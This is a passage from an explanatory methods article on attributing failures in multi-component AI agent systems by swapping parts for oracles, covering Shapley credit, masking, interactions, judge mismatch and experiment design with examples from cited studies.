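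Similar doubts arose when researchers began using Shapley values to explain which inputs matter to a model. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that this use creates mathematical problems, and that solving them adds complications such as the need for causal reasoning. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that the value isn't unique in this setting, since several methods based on it solve the same problem differently. Some of these methods compare each input with a baseline, so their results also depend on the baseline.

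A substitution measures a component against its replacement, so the result depends on the replacement chosen. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of changing the members of a team of agents on PlanCraft, a planning task set in Minecraft. In teams with an orchestrator, removing agents concentrated the credit on a few of them, while giving agents a different language model spread it almost evenly (0.93, against 0.58 for removal, on a scale where 1 means equal shares). Both results are valid, because an agent can be essential to the team even if a different model would do its job just as well.

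### What a complete set of swaps can find

*CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tests swaps in agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. It divides an agent's work into four roles: reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and writing the final answer. It fills each role with either the model after reinforcement learning or the same model before it, and measures the accuracy of all 16 combinations. The trained model is better than the untrained one but is not an oracle.

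Training raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on a set of single-step questions by 31.6 points. Using the trained model only for reasoning raised accuracy by 0.1 points, using it only for decisions lowered accuracy by 2.5, and using it for both raised accuracy by 6.4. Someone who tested one role at a time would have dismissed both, but their Shapley values are 10.3 and 5.8 points, together about half of the total gain. The pattern was reversed for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The gains from using the trained model for each of the four roles alone add up to 34.6 points, but the full gain was only 19.5, so the roles partly compensated for one another.

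Each added component doubles the number of possible combinations. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components added to a language-model agent. It found 183 cases that broke the usual pattern of diminishing returns, in which a component adds less when more of the others are present. Picking the best remaining component at each step is therefore unreliable.

One method changes a single agent at a time and leaves the rest unchanged. Lu, Huang and colleagues found that it identified the most important agents as well as the complete methods did, with between a half and a twelfth of the computation. It fails when agents duplicate one another. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a team in which every agent has an identical clone. Removing any one agent changes nothing, so the method gives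 no agent any credit.

Asking a language model what would have happened without a given agent takes even less computation. On PlanCraft, Lu, Huang and colleagues found that such predictions disagreed with real runs in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the system failed. A more capable model was not consistently more accurate.

### When another part hides the repair

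A repair can also show no effect because a later part doesn't use the improved output, which is called masking. Alzahrani gives the example of a simulated investment agent that contains no language model. A detector estimates whether the market is rising, stagnant or in crisis. A generator then produces scenarios for the coming returns, and an allocator chooses a portfolio. The measure of success is the Sharpe ratio, which is average return divided by volatility.

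The detector was poor, recognising only 7% of crisis days in the harder versions of the market. Yet giving the generator the true state of the market changed the Sharpe ratio by only 0.041, with a 95% interval of ±0.153. Alzahrani then bypassed the generator and gave the allocator scenarios from clean historical data for the true market state. The ratio rose from 0.465 to 1.141, more than closing the gap with a reference policy that knew the market state.

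Even when the generator was given the true market state, its scenarios reproduced only 29% of the real difference in average returns between rising markets and crises. A perfect detector therefore couldn't help much, because the generator discarded most of the information the detector supplied.

Alzahrani therefore leaves open whether the detector is sound. The bypass experiment used the true market state throughout, so it did not test the real detector with clean scenarios. If that combination had also done well, a better detector would be unnecessary, but if it had done badly, the system would need both repairs. A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one. A recovery shows that the replaced part was limiting the system, but if there is no recovery, the part may be sound, its fault may be masked, or there may have been too few runs.

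A researcher can look for masking by testing whether the next part responds to its input. Alzahrani suspected that the allocator ignored expected returns, and replaced rising-market scenarios with crisis scenarios. The allocator changed its portfolio by about as much as an ideal policy would have, and in a similar direction. That ruled out the allocator as the mask and left the generator. For the email assistant, a researcher could change the order record from "refund pending" to "refund sent" and see whether the language model's drafts change.

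A repair that improves a component by that component's own standard may not improve the whole system, so the whole system still needs to be rerun. After Alzahrani repaired the generator, its scenarios reflected the direction of the difference between market states much better, but they made the difference about twice as large as it should have been. The Sharpe ratio changed by only 0.075 ± 0.174.

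### When the system cannot act on the repair

A limited range of available actions can also hide a gain. Alzahrani gave several policies the same perfect knowledge of the market but different freedom to use it. Switching between two standard portfolios improved the Sharpe ratio by only 0.07 ± 0.08 over the best fixed blend of the two, so perfect knowledge seemed to have little value. Allowing a separate portfolio for each market state raised the gain to 0.28 ± 0.08.

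An email assistant that could only send one of three fixed templates, all confirming a refund, would have the same problem. Substituting a perfect judge would seem useless, because none of the templates would be an honest reply. Before interpreting a null result, the researcher should check that some permitted action would have avoided the failure.

### What eight combinations could and could not settle

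The generator passes three things to the allocator: the scenarios themselves, the average return of each asset, and the covariances, which describe how assets move together. Alzahrani tested all eight combinations of keeping each one or replacing it with clean data, using six simulated markets. The table shows the most informative combinations.

| Replaced with clean data | Change in Sharpe ratio | 95% interval |
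|---|---|---|
| Covariances | −0.001 | ±0.001 |
| Averages | +0.020 | ±0.206 |
| Scenarios | +0.079 | ±0.066 |
| Averages and scenarios | +0.221 | ±0.160 |
| All three | +0.218 | ±0.164 |

The test established that repairing the averages and scenarios together helps, but it showed no gain from repairing the covariances. The estimated interaction between averages and scenarios was 0.120, more than half of the total gain, but its interval was ±0.184, so the data can't show whether the two repairs strengthen each other or their separate gains simply add.

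They also can't show whether the averages matter once the scenarios are right. The estimate is 0.221 − 0.079 = 0.142, but Alzahrani had not kept the individual run results needed to calculate an interval around it. The experiment also recorded only the Sharpe ratio, so some combinations may have earned more by taking larger risks.

### A judge that meets unfamiliar drafts

Replacing the generator also changes what the judge has to assess. For instance, the mathematics verifier that Zhou and colleagues tested caught 68% of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. An invented example shows how this can hide the benefit of a better generator. In it, the verifier accepts 90% of right answers throughout.

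| Generator | Right before filtering | Wrong answers accepted | Right after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 32% | 80.8% |
| Better, with equally obvious errors | 80% | 32% | 91.8% |
| Better, with subtler errors | 80% | 83% | 81.3% |

The better generator halves the number of wrong answers, but the system's score rises by only half a point. A researcher who looked only at the final result would conclude that the generator hardly mattered.

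Mismatch can also make a good substitute look bad. For example, a reward model trained on a language model's chatty replies may give low scores to a person's short ones. To check for this, the researcher can measure the judge's error rates on both the substitute's drafts and the original's. The researcher can also take the oracle's drafts from the original generator, by drawing a very large pool and having a person pick an acceptable one, so that the draft is correct but still resembles those the judge usually scores. Retuning the judge to the new generator is reasonable too, but it means that both the generator and the judge have changed, so the researcher should report the results with and without retuning.

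Switching models partway through an answer can create a mismatch within it. In Chandradevan and colleagues' experiment, one model often had to continue text the other had written. They checked their software by running each model through it alone. Accuracy was within about a point of the original software's in 28 of 32 comparisons, and within 2.3 points in the other four. This rules out large faults in the software, but not an effect of switching, because the check involved no switching.

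### Extra information and extra computing

Parikh and Zitnick's rule is that human stand-ins should see only what the original component sees, and the same rule applies to any oracle. Nushi and colleagues hid the image from the workers who repaired the captioner's language model, so that the workers couldn't use information the model didn't have. If the oracle must have extra information, the researcher can give the same information to the original component and see how much of the gain from the substitution remains.

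Information can also leak through the text that one component passes to the next. An expert's plan may contain the answer, so the agent only has to copy it. Similarly, in the search agents, the trained model's reasoning may state the answer, in which case some of the credit given to reasoning belongs to the step that writes the answer.

A search query affects which pages come back, and it also stays in the text that the model reads. Chandradevan and colleagues separated these two effects in two of the agents by fixing the retrieved passages in advance and repeating all 16 combinations. The credit for query-writing fell by 60% to 100%, so most of it had come from better passages rather than from the wording of the query. Giving the untrained model the trained model's passages added at most 3 points, while letting the trained model do the reasoning added 11 to 22.

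Unequal computing time causes a similar confusion. Suppose the email assistant's judge compares each pair of drafts once and picks the right one 80% of the time, while its replacement uses five times as much computing time and is right 94% of the time. A majority vote over five independent attempts by the original judge would also be right 94% of the time. In practice, repeated attempts share errors, so the gain would be smaller, and the researcher has to run the comparison to measure it.

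In one real case, training seemed to improve the search agents' decisions about when to stop searching. To test this, Chandradevan and colleagues replaced those decisions with a fixed number of searches for every question. The best fixed number came within one point of the fully trained agent's accuracy. For one agent, it was one search on single-step questions and two on harder ones. The agent had apparently learned how much to search for each type of question, rather than how to recognise when it had enough evidence. The researchers chose the best number using the test questions, which slightly favours the fixed rule.

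### Right answers for the wrong reasons

With enough drafts, a generator may produce an acceptable answer by chance. Suppose no refund has gone out, and the email assistant's language model can't read the order record, but 2% of its drafts happen to tell the customer that no refund has gone out. A pool of 16 drafts contains at least one of these 28% of the time, and a pool of 256 does 99% of the time. With pools of 256, the decision rule would attribute nearly all the failures to search or judgment, although the fault is in the generator. It might also attribute a failure to judgment when a careful judge rejected a draft whose explanation made no sense.

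Many studies can't detect this because they check only the final answer. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, count a solution as correct if its answer matches the official one. One remedy is to read a sample of the successful drafts. Another is to change the record so that it shows a refund has gone out, then generate new drafts. If the language model still writes in 2% of them that no refund has gone out, its occasional correct statements did not depend on the record.

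A component can also get credit for satisfying the scoring rule. In Chandradevan and colleagues' main results for Qwen2.5-7B, the answer-writing step accounted for 38% of the gain on single-step questions, under scoring that required an exact match in a properly marked answer. Under more lenient scoring, its share fell to −5%, so training had mostly taught the model to present its answers in the right form. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the answer-writing step kept most of its credit under the lenient scoring, which suggests that the content had improved too.

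### One model in several roles

The generator and judge are often the same language model with different prompts, so swapping one of them replaces a role rather than a separate mechanism. Fine-tuning the model to judge better may also change how it writes. A researcher who wants to repair only the judge can avoid this by fine-tuning a second copy of the model and using it only as the judge.

Generation and judgment may overlap. Verifiers often solve a problem themselves before assessing someone else's solution, so an apparent fault in judgment may be an inability to solve the problem. The boundaries between roles are also partly the researcher's choice. Chandradevan and colleagues separated roles by the markers that agents write around each type of text. They counted everything before a search or an answer as reasoning, including planning, combining passages and some formatting. Because a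 model normally writes its reasoning and next decision together, they had to discard the decision and have the other model choose again from the same reasoning.

Researchers can look for separate mechanisms by changing a network's internal activity. In activation patching, they run the network on two similar inputs, copy one component's activity from the second run into the first, and see how the output changes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, warns that such methods systematically miss causes when several components would each produce the same effect, as in the example of the two arsonists.

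Mueller describes a second trap with a story from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder, and the hiker's survival depended on the ducking, but survival did not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived without it. So even if each step depends on the one before, the last step may not depend on the first.

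Measuring only the final output can also hide how components depend on each other. An earlier study of Pythia 70M, a small language model, had found a component that helps the model continue numbered lists, but not what that component relied on. Mueller measured the component's activity instead of the model's output, and found components earlier in the model that detect numbers, lists and increasing sequences. A researcher who swaps parts of an assistant can likewise record what each later part does with its new input, as well as whether the customer gets a good reply.

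### Designing the experiment

A design that deals with these problems combines features of published experiments with further precautions. The last column of the table shows which are which.

| Element | What it guards against | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Run every version on the same inputs | Chance differences between inputs | Alzahrani |
| Swap parts separately and together | Interaction, masking and failures with several causes | Chandradevan and colleagues; Alzahrani |
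| Swap in a different part of equal quality | Effects of the swap itself | Inference |
| Match information and computing time | An oracle that knows more or works longer | Partly from Nushi and colleagues and Chandradevan and colleagues; the general rule is an inference |
| Check reasons and changed facts | Lucky successes | Inference |
| Give intervals, including for interactions | Reading noise as a cause | Alzahrani |
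| State where the claim applies | Treating one result as a general fact | Alzahrani; Halpern and Pearl |

The equal-quality swap is a placebo, like the random rewards in the training experiments. In the earlier example with 1,000 messages, a stand-in no more accurate than the reward model repaired 90 of its 100 failures because the two made independent errors. It would also spoil 90 of the 900 successes, leaving the system no better than before. A researcher who reran only the failures would report 90% recovery and blame the original judge. Rerunning every message prevents that mistake, and the placebo shows how many repairs come from merely replacing the judge. For the email assistant, a suitable placebo might be a second reward model trained on the same data from a different random start.

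Running the same inputs through every version matters most when measuring an interaction, because an interaction combines the errors of four results. In the opening example, testing each of the four versions on a different set of 100 messages would give an interaction of 25 points with a 95% interval of about ±17. Using the same 100 messages for all four would narrow the interval to about ±10. Where possible, the versions should also share their stored drafts. Some randomness may still remain. Chandradevan and colleagues saw variation of about one point between supposedly identical runs, and divided the credit among roles only when the total gain was at least four points.

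Alzahrani proposes recording each conclusion with its evidence, the limits within which it holds, and a verdict of supported, unsupported, unresolved or not evaluated. The record should name the behaviour as well as the system, because the part that causes errors may not be the part that causes misbehaviour. For example, Lu, Huang and colleagues found that in a medical team of agents, the agents that improved diagnostic accuracy could lower the team's ethics score.

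For the email assistant, an entry might read: "On these 100 refund messages, with this pool size, 29 of the 60 failures needed both a better draft and a better judge. The evidence supports this claim. We did not evaluate it for other kinds of message, larger pools, or the training that shaped the language model."
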